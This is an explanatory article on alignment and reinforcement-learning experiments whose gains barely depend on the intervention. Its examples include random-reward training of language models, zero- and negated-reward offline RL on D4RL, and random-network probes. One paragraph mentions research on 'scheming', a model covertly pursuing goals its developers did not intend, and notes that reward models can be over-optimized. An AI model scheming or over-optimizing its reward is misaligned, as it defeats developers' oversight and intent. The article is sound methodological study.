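# Alignment experiments whose results barely depend on the intervention being tested

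## What it means for a result not to depend on the intervention

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a reward for every correct answer, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 29.1 percentage points. When they trained the same model but chose which answers to reward by coin flip, its score rose by 21.4 points.

Most of that improvement did not require anyone to know which answers were right. Similar results turn up in several parts of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. An experimenter changes something (a reward, a set of human judgements, the network under study), gets a good result and credits the change. This change is the *intervention*. Somebody later runs a *placebo condition* and gets almost the same result. A placebo condition keeps the whole procedure but removes the information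 in the intervention, as the coin flip does.

### Rewards, probes and controls

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word. The rule it uses to choose, in practice a large neural network, is its *policy*. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its movements. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm scores behaviour with a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits problems with checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer with the known solution and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model attempts each question several times, and their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others.

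Much of what people want from a model has no answer key. For this developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking which of two responses is better, and fit a *reward model* to them, a second network that gives any response a score. Finally they train the first model to write responses that score well. A common way to fit the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

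exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of judgements should favour A. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert warns that a model can over-optimize it.

Other alignment researchers study what happens inside networks, commonly with a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes a text) and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. When the probe predicts well, researchers often infer that the network represents that property.

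A *baseline* is the score from which a gain is measured, 49.4% in the opening case. A *control* is a condition that researchers run for comparison, and an *ablation* is a rerun with one component removed or replaced. A *confound* is another cause that changes along with the intervention and could produce the result without it. The choice of control determines which question the experiment answers. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine, while comparing it with water measures the combined effect of caffeine and everything else in the coffee.

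### The placebo share

A simple number for how little a result depends on the intervention is the *placebo share*:

placebo share = gain under the placebo condition / gain under the real intervention,

with both gains measured from the same baseline. In the opening case it is 21.4 / 29.1, or about 74%. A share near zero means that the gain disappears along with the information. Near 100%, the information made no measurable difference. The share can also exceed 100%, if the placebo did better, or fall below zero, if the placebo made the model worse.

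Even with a share of 74%, the correct rewards had an effect, because they raised the score by 7.7 points more than the coin flips did. Concluding that 74% of the original improvement had nothing to do with correctness would require assuming that whatever the coin flips did to the model also happened, to the same extent, in the run with correct rewards, but the two runs may have reached their scores in different ways.

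*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) also explains that a ratio of two noisy measurements is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, because small errors there can change the result greatly. The classic remedy is a method that Fieller published in 1940. The test in the opening case has 500 questions. If we treat the three scores (before training, after correct rewards, after random rewards) as independent samples of 500, Fieller's method gives a wide but informative 95% interval for the share, from roughly 57% to 91%.

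Suppose another method gains 4 points on the same test and its placebo gains 3. The placebo's share is 75%, almost the same as before, but each gain now has a standard error of about 3 points. Fieller's method then can't exclude any value of the share. The placebo might account for all of the gain or none of it, or it might even lower the score. Franz stresses that a better formula can't solve this problem, because any method that always returns a finite interval can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. Medical statisticians had the same problem with the "proportion explained", a ratio meant to show how much of a treatment's effect a substitute measurement captures. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, the confidence intervals for this ratio are large unless the treatment effect exceeds four standard errors. By the rough count above, the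 gain from correct rewards in the opening case is about ten standard errors, while the imaginary 4-point gain is little more than one.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they leave out variation between training runs, which can be very large. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran random-reward training 16 times on one saved version of the open model OLMo-2. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A placebo share based on that run would be very different from one based on the average.

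### Four situations behind similar scores

Suppose the real run and the placebo run both finish well above the baseline and close to each other. At least four things could explain this result.

The intervention may do nothing, and the gain itself may not be real. Both scores can rise through chance, through reporting only the best of many saved versions of a model, or through a statistical procedure that finds effects in noise. Anyone who adopted the method because of such a result would not benefit from it.

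Alternatively, the procedure works, but not because of the intervention's content. Whatever the rewards are, training gives the model practice on relevant questions and may teach it the answer format that the test expects. The trained model really is better, and a user may have no complaint, but the explanation for the improvement is wrong. That mistake becomes expensive when somebody pays for more accurate labels in the belief that the labels caused the improvement. Hunter and colleagues describe an education trial with a similar worry. Its researchers sent pupils educational text messages during school closures and measured effort separately, to learn whether the messages taught arithmetic or only got children to try harder. They found no substantial change in effort.

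The intervention may also work without the measure showing it. If a test is so easy that almost any trained policy scores near the top, an excellent reward and a worthless one will get similar scores. A placebo condition alone cannot detect this. Laboratory scientists add a *positive control*, something already known to work, and check that the test detects its effect. In a drug screen that Hunter and colleagues cite, the researchers treated some samples with an antibiotic known to stop bacterial film completely. If the film had grown in those samples anyway, the results for the compounds being screened would have been unreliable.

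Finally, the placebo may have an active effect. Hunter and colleagues distinguish a placebo, which researchers often expect to change the outcome, from a treatment that should change nothing. One brain-stimulation study they discuss included both a group who wore electrodes with no current and a group who received no intervention. *Spurious Rewards* contains a counterpart to the second group. When the probability of a reward is set to zero, every answer gets the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to adjust and the model doesn't change. Rewarding answers by coin flip does change the model, and the change can help.

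How much random rewards help depends on the model. Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training phase and one from shortly afterwards, and trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Because random rewards can affect closely related models so differently, they are a poor substitute for a no-treatment control, and a high score under random rewards may hide a real effect of the correct reward.

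Researchers still disagree about which of these descriptions fits the opening case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty reward signals, lists three competing explanations without choosing among them.

In an ordinary null result, the real intervention fails to beat the baseline and the researchers report no gain. The placebo share is useless there because its denominator is close to zero. In the experiments discussed here, by contrast, researchers reported a gain, sometimes a large one, and nothing in the original comparison gave reason for suspicion.

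### Negative controls and the dead salmon

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades under the name *negative controls*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning to the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who held that a cause should have specific effects, and credits Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term in epidemiology. The approach was modelled on laboratory practice, in which experimenters repeat a test with the key ingredient left out or neutralised. Any effect that still appears must have another cause.

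Epidemiologists can seldom leave out an ingredient, so they look for a variable that serves the same purpose. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a study of air pollution and deaths. Today's pollution cannot have caused yesterday's deaths, so if the two are correlated, some third factor must be responsible, and it may distort the main result too.

According to Bots and colleagues, a valid negative control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome of interest, and it must be open to the same biases as the variable it replaces. The coin-flip reward meets the second condition well, since the model, the questions and the algorithm all stay the same. It less clearly meets the first. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but such rewards could still affect accuracy.

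*Negative controls*, a discussion of the method's caveats, notes that a negative control may reveal a bias that doesn't affect the main result, and that a control result near zero may hide two biases that cancel out. In a training experiment, for example, a placebo run's score could stay flat because practice with the format raised it about as much as noisy updates lowered it.

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes the best-known placebo condition for a method of analysis. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They searched for places where the signal differed between photographs and rest, using a threshold common at the time (p < 0.001 at each point). They found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain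 cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

The apparent activity came from running so many tests. A typical scan contains some 130,000 points, so that threshold should yield about 130 false alarms from noise alone. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for this, no active points remained, even at much looser thresholds. They were criticizing researchers who skipped the correction, which was missing from about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage*. Many readers took away a different message, and *Go Figure* (2025) attributes this to the salmon paper's only figure, which shows the salmon only before the correction.

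*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It reserves the term "dead salmon" for a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, a language network, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe predicted whether the review was favourable with nontrivial accuracy, although the network had learned nothing. Some of the accompanying correlations would vanish under the same sort of correction that removed the salmon's apparent brain activity. Effects that are large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a random network are a harder problem, because they will always pass a significance test against chance.

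### Why this matters for alignment

Knowing why a method worked matters more for alignment than for improving a mathematics model. An engineer who is wrong about why the mathematics model improved still has a better model. But people want to rely on alignment methods where they cannot check the output, and there the reason to trust a method is the explanation of why it worked. Suppose an oversight method gives human judges an AI assistant to help them spot errors. If the judges improve only because they spend longer on each question, the improvement is real, but it is not evidence that the assistant will expose errors the judges could not have found by themselves. Similarly, if a probe for deception does equally well on a random network, its performance is not evidence that anyone has located deception in the trained one.

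Weak controls can also make a model look dangerous. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue this about research on "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiasm for those projects collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Because Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, they want researchers to use control conditions and state the more mundane explanations explicitly.

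In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked whether standard datasets of recorded behaviour could be used to test rewards learned from human preferences. They replaced every reward in the data with zero or a constant. On many of the tasks, the resulting policies did as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better, so a high score on those tasks did not show that a method had learned the right reward.

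## Offline reinforcement learning with zero, random and negated rewards

Shin and colleagues studied *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and cannot try new actions. Each record holds a situation, the action the robot took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. This makes a placebo condition easy to run, because an experimenter only has to overwrite the rewards and train again.

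They needed the check for their own method, which fits a reward model to a person's choices between pairs of short clips from the dataset. The reward model then assigns a reward to every record, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains a policy on the labeled records.

### Zero and average rewards

Shin and colleagues took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline algorithms. The datasets cover simulated walking robots, mazes, road traffic and a robot arm in a kitchen. On each one they trained policies with the true rewards, with rewards of zero everywhere, and with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. Their main results come from an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and average three training runs with different random seeds. They summarised the loss from removing the reward information as

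degradation = max(GT − max(AVG, ZERO, RANDOM), 0) / (GT − min(AVG, ZERO, RANDOM)) × 100%.

GT ("ground truth") is the score after training on the true rewards, and AVG and ZERO are the scores after training on the two constants. All the scores measure true performance, regardless of the rewards used in training.

RANDOM is almost certainly the score of a policy that acts at random, not of one trained on random rewards. For the halfcheetah robot, it is −285.8 on all five datasets, and it stays the same when Shin and colleagues switch to three other algorithms. Training on different data with different algorithms would not give identical scores.

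In maze2d-umaze, a policy steers a ball to a target in a small maze. The score was 104.4 with the true rewards, 56.5 with the average reward and 55.0 with zero, while the random policy scored 49.5. The degradation is therefore (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87.3%. The halfcheetah-medium dataset records a moderately skilled policy running forward. The score there was 4,096.0 with the true rewards, 3,984.4 with the average reward and 3,898.3 with zero, while the random policy scored −285.8. The degradation is 111.6 / 4,381.8, or 2.5%. On hopper-medium, a similar dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, the average reward (1,192.8) did slightly better than the true one (1,152.1), so the formula returns 0%. That small advantage may be noise, since there were three runs and no reported spread.

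When the random policy has the lowest score, as it does in these three cases, the formula is closely related to the placebo share. If we measure both gains relative to the random policy, the better constant has a placebo share of about 97% on halfcheetah-medium and 13% on maze2d-umaze.

Shin and colleagues scored their learned rewards on a different scale, where the random policy gets 0 and training on the true rewards gets 100. Converting the results for constant rewards to this scale shows how strongly a good score on each dataset suggests that the learned rewards helped. The last column gives the range of learned-reward scores across five ways of choosing which clips to compare. A program supplied the preferences using the true reward.

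| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 95.5 | 97.5 | 94.4 to 103.0 |
| hopper-medium | 83.4 | 103.6 | 89.4 to 93.6 |
| maze2d-umaze | 10.0 | 12.8 | 61.3 to 93.5 |
| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | −15.9 | 44.4 to 86.4 |

On halfcheetah-medium, a learned reward's seemingly perfect score of 100 is weak evidence that the reward is good, because a reward of zero scores 95.5 and one of the learned rewards scored lower than that. On hopper-medium, the constant average reward beat every learned one. High scores are much better evidence in the mazes, where neither zero nor the average reward comes close to them. Six volunteers supplied preferences for the larger maze, and a policy trained on their pooled answers reached a raw score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true rewards and 34.5 for zero.

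For their main comparison, Shin and colleagues kept only datasets with a degradation above 20%, so that learned rewards had room to improve on the constants. Five of the 17 qualified. One of them, halfcheetah-random, is at the threshold (19.98% before rounding), and zero reward still scores 80 there. They also built tasks that are never performed in the recordings. In one, the recorded robot moves between random points, while the person wants it to circle counterclockwise. No recording contains a complete circle, but the policy trained on preferences learned to make one.

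### Copying, and the information in a constant

In the GRPO experiments on language models, giving every answer the same reward leaves the model unchanged. But an offline algorithm given identical rewards can still learn from the recorded actions, and most offline algorithms are designed to stay close to those actions.

AWR trains the policy to reproduce each recorded action with a weight of exp((R − V) / β), where R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the total reward the algorithm expects from that situation, and β is a fixed constant. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero and every weight equals exp(0) = 1. AWR is then exactly equivalent to *behaviour cloning*, which copies the recorded actions without using rewards and so produces a good policy when the recorded behaviour is good.

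Shin and colleagues give this as the reason why datasets of expert behaviour need no reward. Their AWR results are weak support for it, because AWR did badly on expert data even with the true rewards. On halfcheetah-expert it scored 467.8 with the true rewards and 493.1 with zero rewards, a degradation of 0%. Both policies were unsuccessful, so their similar scores are like the results of an experiment whose positive control failed. Another algorithm, BEAR, is better evidence, because it scored 11,329 with the true rewards on the same dataset and still reached near-expert performance, 10,628, with zero rewards.

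The result also depends on the algorithm when training succeeds. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR's degradation was 4.6%. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions and deliberately marks down unfamiliar ones, scored 5,602.9 with the true rewards but only 1,145.4 with the average reward and −512.2 with zero. By the same formula its degradation is about 73%. (Shin and colleagues print 79.6%, because for the other algorithms they divide by the size of the true-reward score. That version misbehaves when the score is near zero, and one traffic dataset gets a degradation of 392%.)

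A constant reward other than zero can carry information. Recordings of the hopper end when it falls, so a positive constant gives longer recordings a larger total reward, and AWR gives more weight to the actions that kept the robot upright.

Researchers had already found this problem in imitation learning, where the learner sees demonstrations but not the reward. Shin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Pedro Freire and colleagues, which found that a reward of +1 everywhere, or −1 everywhere, is often enough to imitate a trained policy on standard benchmarks. A reward of +1 per step encourages a robot to stay up if falling ends the episode, and −1 per step encourages it to hurry if reaching a goal ends the episode. Good imitation on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered the demonstrator's reward. In 2018, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues had described a related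 bias in popular imitation methods, some of which use learned rewards that are always positive and so include a bonus for survival.

### Random and negated rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained policies with the true rewards replaced by zero, by random numbers between 0 and 1, or by the same rewards with the sign reversed. A negated reward keeps all the information in the true reward but reverses the goal, so it is not strictly a placebo. An algorithm that succeeded in maximizing it would do as badly as possible at the real task.

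The study ran five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, come with proofs that they are suitably cautious about actions the data don't cover. Two others, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), are widely used in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from past behaviour and a target total reward. The study trained about 16,000 policies, including those used to choose settings, and each final result is an average over ten new seeds.

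The table gives ATAC's results on six datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. A "medium" dataset comes from one moderately skilled policy, "medium-replay" from many policies at different stages of training, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of moderate and expert behaviour. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the records in which the hopper or walker2d, a two-legged robot, falls. The fourth column shows the results with the true reward after the same deletion. Halfcheetah never ends an episode early, so its data needed no deletion.

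| Dataset | Copying | True reward | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
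| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, training with any of the three wrong rewards worked better than training with the true one, and far better than behaviour cloning, so copying the data cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues attribute the rest to a "survival instinct", a tendency of cautious algorithms to stay in situations that the data cover, which helps when the data make staying there a good strategy. On expert data, wrong rewards barely lowered ATAC's performance.

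Training with wrong rewards failed when the dataset allowed several ways to behave. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scored 22 to 51 points lower with wrong rewards than with the true reward on the same edited data. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, its score fell by about half, to below that of plain copying. That dataset contains long runs of very different quality, and without a meaningful reward, nothing in training favors the good ones.

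On halfcheetah-medium, the placebo share of zero reward depends on the baseline. It is about 84% measured from a random policy but only 10% measured from behaviour cloning, over which the true reward added 9.0 points and zero reward added 0.9. The 84% matters when judging whether a high score proves that a reward model is good, because behaviour cloning alone produces most of the score. The 10% is more informative about whether the algorithm uses rewards at all, and it suggests that nearly all of the improvement over behaviour cloning depended on the true reward.

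The decision transformer's performance hardly depended on the rewards. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, it scored 78.8 with the true rewards and between 78.3 and 81.1 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't explicitly maximize the total reward. IQL and CQL appeared much more sensitive. On walker2d-medium, for example, CQL fell from 81.4 to 2.0 when the rewards were zero.

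Much of this sensitivity comes from deleting the falls rather than from changing the rewards. When Li and colleagues deleted the falls but kept the true rewards, CQL failed on walker2d-medium, scoring only 2.1, and IQL's score there dropped from 78.4 to 39.3, lower than with any of the three wrong rewards. They suspect that training becomes unstable without the signals that mark the end of an episode. The deletion made little difference to ATAC and PSPI on most datasets, so their results are a better guide to the effect of rewards on the hopper and walker2d.

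The true reward also influenced the wrong-reward results, because Li and colleagues used it to choose settings. For every dataset and type of reward, they tried up to four settings per algorithm and kept the one that performed best under the true reward. Someone without the true reward could not choose this way, so the scores may overstate the performance they would get. This can't explain the decision transformer's results, because Li and colleagues did not tune it.

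The Meta-World results were similarly mixed. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts by a scripted controller, 100 of them with added noise, and tested the trained policies on new goals. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for copying. On the drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate fell from 72% with the true reward to 35% with zero reward, while copying reached 88%. They had changed the simulator so that an episode ended on success. They note that without this change every recording would last 500 steps, and the data would generally no longer favour the right behaviour.

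### A flawed benchmark or a useful property

These results reveal a flaw in the benchmark as a way to compare methods of learning rewards. Li and colleagues extend this criticism to the evaluation of offline algorithms in general. An algorithm may rank first because it maximizes rewards well or because its caution happens to suit the dataset, and the usual score can't distinguish the two. They recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one.

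Li and colleagues also think an algorithm that works with a poor reward would suit a hospital or a robotics company, which may find it easier to collect recordings of acceptable behaviour than to write down a correct reward. The organisation also wouldn't have to record harmful behaviour to teach a system what to avoid. In a further experiment on 16 simulated safety tasks, the researchers deleted every record that incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, chosen after the fact, did so on seven. But ATAC often earned less reward, and on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle it exceeded the limit several times over.

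The advantage exists only when the recorded behaviour already suits the user. With hopper-medium, a careless reward can be enough to make the robot hop forward, but even a careful one may have little effect if the user wants it to do something else. Li and colleagues give the more serious example of data that contain racial or gender bias, which relabelling with a better reward may not remove. A user also can't tell from the training run which case applies. Li and colleagues knew that their wrong-reward policies were good because they could score them with the true reward. Human preferences are most useful where no such reward exists. In those settings, a method that ignores preferences could look as successful as one that follows them until somebody asks for behaviour that the data don't favour.

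### Datasets in later work on preferences

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) observe that most papers on learning from preferences offline had tested on D4RL. Because of the two studies above, they built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that walk and hop. Most of the recordings come from policies at many stages of training, and they stopped training when the success rate was near 50%.

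They then ran the check themselves, training IQL on zero, random and negated rewards. On the eight main Meta-World tasks, success rates were between 56% and 100% with the true rewards, between 0.2% and 26% with zero rewards, and at most 2.4% with negated rewards. Some insensitivity to the reward remains. On the sweep-into task, training with zero reward gave a 25% success rate, nearly a third of the rate with the true reward.

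Both studies include box-close, a task in which the robot arm has to put a lid on a box, and the results show how much depends on the recordings. With Li and colleagues' data, IQL succeeded 58% of the time when trained on the true reward and 54% when trained on zero reward. With Choi and colleagues' data, the rates were 93% and 0.5%. The algorithm and the task have the same names in both studies, but Li and colleagues recorded a scripted expert with added noise and ended episodes on success, so copying the recorded actions alone succeeded 57% of the time.

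Established methods looked much weaker on the new data. Given 500 preferences, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model led to a 9.6% success rate at pressing a button from above. Shin and colleagues' method reached 12.1%, the same as a reward of zero, while the true reward reached 88.3%. On the sweep-into task, four of the five established methods scored between 20% and 26%, again about the level of zero reward. Other tasks were easier, and the standard reward model led to a 98% success rate at opening a drawer, compared with 26% for zero reward. Choi and colleagues' own method, which asks people to place clips in a ranked list, reached 67% on the button task. Because zero reward does so badly there, this is good evidence that the method had learned something about the reward.

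Two later papers, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) and *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024), build their preference data by sampling pairs of clips from D4RL. The D4RL mazes passed Shin and colleagues' test, so this is not necessarily a mistake, but a result on one of the insensitive datasets should be reported with a zero-reward score for comparison. The first paper includes a policy trained on the true rewards for reference, but on halfcheetah-medium, a policy trained on no reward information could also come close to such a reference.

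*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' datasets and cites the survival instinct as a reason. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also avoid relying on D4RL, testing mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite and also on tasks from Meta-World and from Adroit, a simulated robot hand. The check is still needed on better data, because Choi and colleagues ran theirs with IQL and the result can depend on the algorithm. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, one algorithm did almost as well without the reward, while another failed.

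## Why a cautious learner can succeed without the right reward

The simplest explanation for success without a reward is that the learner copies the recorded behaviour. AWR with zero rewards is behaviour cloning, and Shin and colleagues note that many algorithms that estimate the value of each action also keep the policy close to that behaviour.

But copying should produce a policy about as good as the recorded behaviour, and some policies trained on wrong rewards were much better. In the hopper-medium recordings, the robot stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of 1,000. A behaviour-cloning policy lasted 541 steps, while the ATAC policy that Li and colleagues trained with zero reward lasted 999.7. That policy can't have learned to stay up from the reward, since the reward was the same everywhere.

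Li and colleagues explain the result by combining a property of the algorithms, *pessimism*, with a property of many datasets, *positive data bias*.

### Pessimism as a constraint

An algorithm that learns by trial and error can afford to be optimistic. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such an algorithm inflates its estimates for unfamiliar actions so that the agent tries them and collects informative data. An offline algorithm can't try anything, so its overestimates would go uncorrected. It therefore does the opposite and lowers its estimates where the data are thin. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), for example, estimates the value of action a in situation s as

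Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next) − Γ(s, a),

where r is the estimated reward, V(next) is the estimated value of what follows, and Γ is a penalty that grows with the uncertainty.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the usual reason for subtracting uncertainty from value estimates. When an algorithm chooses among several options, a poor one may look best if the data contain only a few trials of it and those trials happened to go well. Subtracting the uncertainty guards against this mistake, and the algorithm can then do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they barely cover the others.

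Li and colleagues prove that pessimism also has a side effect. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, even though nobody designed it to:

maximise V_given(π) subject to V_out(π) ≤ 0.

Here V_given(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the rewards in the dataset, whether or not those rewards are correct. V_out(π) is the expected number of times that π takes an action that never appears in the data for that situation. In tasks without a fixed end, both totals give less weight to later steps. Since V_out can't be negative, the constraint allows only policies that never take actions outside the data. This is the "survival instinct" in the paper's title.

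In the proof, a pessimistic algorithm is one that does nearly as well as possible on every reward in a family at once. These rewards all match the dataset's rewards on recorded actions but may be very low on other actions. One member of the family is the given reward minus a penalty λ for every unrecorded action. Suppose an episode has H steps and every reward in the data lies between −1 and 1. An episode that stays within the data then totals at least −H, while an episode that leaves totals at most H − λ. If λ is greater than 2H, every episode that leaves is worse than every episode that stays, so a policy can do well on this reward only by staying within the data.

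ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms can be pessimistic enough for this argument to apply, at least when there are finitely many situations and actions. Li and colleagues don't prove the same for CQL or IQL, so those two algorithms' erratic results under wrong rewards don't count against the theory.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small grid that contains a key, some walls and patches of lava. The agent has 20 steps, and in each it can move forward, turn left or turn right. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The dataset holds 100 copies of an optimal route to the key and 400 copies of a route that touches lava. A route ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are up.

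Behaviour cloning takes the most common action in each situation, so it walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI scored 0.92, the best possible result, whether it was given the true reward or a zero, random or negated one.

The calculation is simplest when all rewards are zero. PEVI gives any action it has never seen a fixed low value, the floor. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the floor for zero rewards is −1 if we leave out the extra penalty for rarely seen actions, which they say this example doesn't need. No recording continues beyond the lava, so every action there is worth −1. The recorded steps into the lava add no reward, so that route is also worth −1. The recordings of the route to the key last until the final step, so the floor never applies and that route is worth 0. The agent therefore heads for the key, even though the key and the lava have the same reward.

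Negating the reward, so that touching the lava earns a point and reaching the key costs one, requires more pessimism. With a floor of −1, the lava route would be worth about 0 and the key route about −0.9, so the agent would choose the lava. Li and colleagues set the floor at −2 or lower for this reward, which lowers the lava route's value to about −1 or less, so the agent chooses the key.

### Positive data bias and the theorem

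In this grid, the only way to stay within the data for all 20 steps is to reach the key. Li and colleagues generalise this into a definition. Take some set of possible rewards, which need not include the true one. A dataset is *positively biased* for that set if every policy that solves the constrained problem with one of those rewards is also close to optimal under the true reward:

V_true(π*) − V_true(π) ≤ ε,

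where π* is the optimal policy and V_true is the expected total of the true reward. The full definition also allows for policies that solve the problem only approximately. The degree of bias is 1/ε, so it is infinite when such policies lose nothing.

Data from an optimal policy have infinite bias, because a learner can stay within them only by following that policy. But the data needn't come from an expert. Four-fifths of the episodes in the grid are failures, and there the learner benefits from a *length bias*, which means that longer recordings show better behaviour. Ordinary data collection can produce this bias. For instance, people may stop a robot before it damages itself, or end a recording when the robot takes too long to reach its goal.

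Expert data can also lack the bias. If an expert very occasionally makes a serious mistake, behaviour cloning would copy it just as rarely. But the constraint only requires that an action appear in the data, so a policy could make the same mistake constantly without violating the constraint.

The theorem assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do, that the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and that the dataset is positively biased for the chosen set of rewards. It also needs some technical conditions. Training on any reward in the set then gives, with high probability, a policy π̂ for which

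V_true(π*) − V_true(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

and, in tasks of fixed length,

probability that π̂ ever leaves the data ≤ ι.

O(ι) means at most a constant multiple of the error term ι, which shrinks towards zero as pessimism and the amount of data increase. Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias.

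Much of the first guarantee follows from the definition of positive bias: a dataset has it if solving the constrained problem with a wrong reward is good enough. Proving that ordinary algorithms solve that problem was harder. Whether a particular dataset has the bias is an empirical question. The guarantee about staying within the data doesn't depend on the bias. If the data contain only safe situations, a sufficiently pessimistic policy should stay safe under any reward, even if it accomplishes nothing useful.

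### Estimating the bias

To measure the bias in practice, Li and colleagues train an algorithm on the three wrong rewards, score the policies with the true reward and compute

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible score and the other terms are the scores after training on each wrong reward. Suppose we take the expert score of 100 as J*. ATAC's lowest score on hopper-medium was 91.5, with negated rewards, so the estimate is 100 / 8.5, or about 11.8. On hopper-medium-replay the lowest score was 48.1 and the estimate is only 1.9. On hopper-expert all three scores exceeded 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

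The estimated bias depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. For walker2d-medium it is 3.7 with ATAC but 1.0 with CQL, which almost always failed on that dataset without the original rewards. A low estimate doesn't mean that the reward mattered. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, including the true one, yet the estimated bias is 1.02, close to the value for a score of zero. Comparing results with the true-reward run is a better way to judge whether an experiment depends on its reward.

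Computing the estimate also requires the true reward. Li and colleagues say future work could look for a way to measure the bias without running offline algorithms.

### What happens when the data don't help

If the theory is right, a pessimistic agent should still survive when trained on data without a positive bias, but survival should no longer be enough for a high score. The hopper-medium-replay results fit this prediction closely. The recordings in this dataset are varied and last only 197 steps on average. PSPI trained with zero reward kept the hopper up for the full 1,000 steps in every test, but scored 32.4, compared with 101.4 for the true reward. The true reward gives one point for each step the hopper stays up, plus its forward speed, which would explain how a robot that never falls can score poorly.

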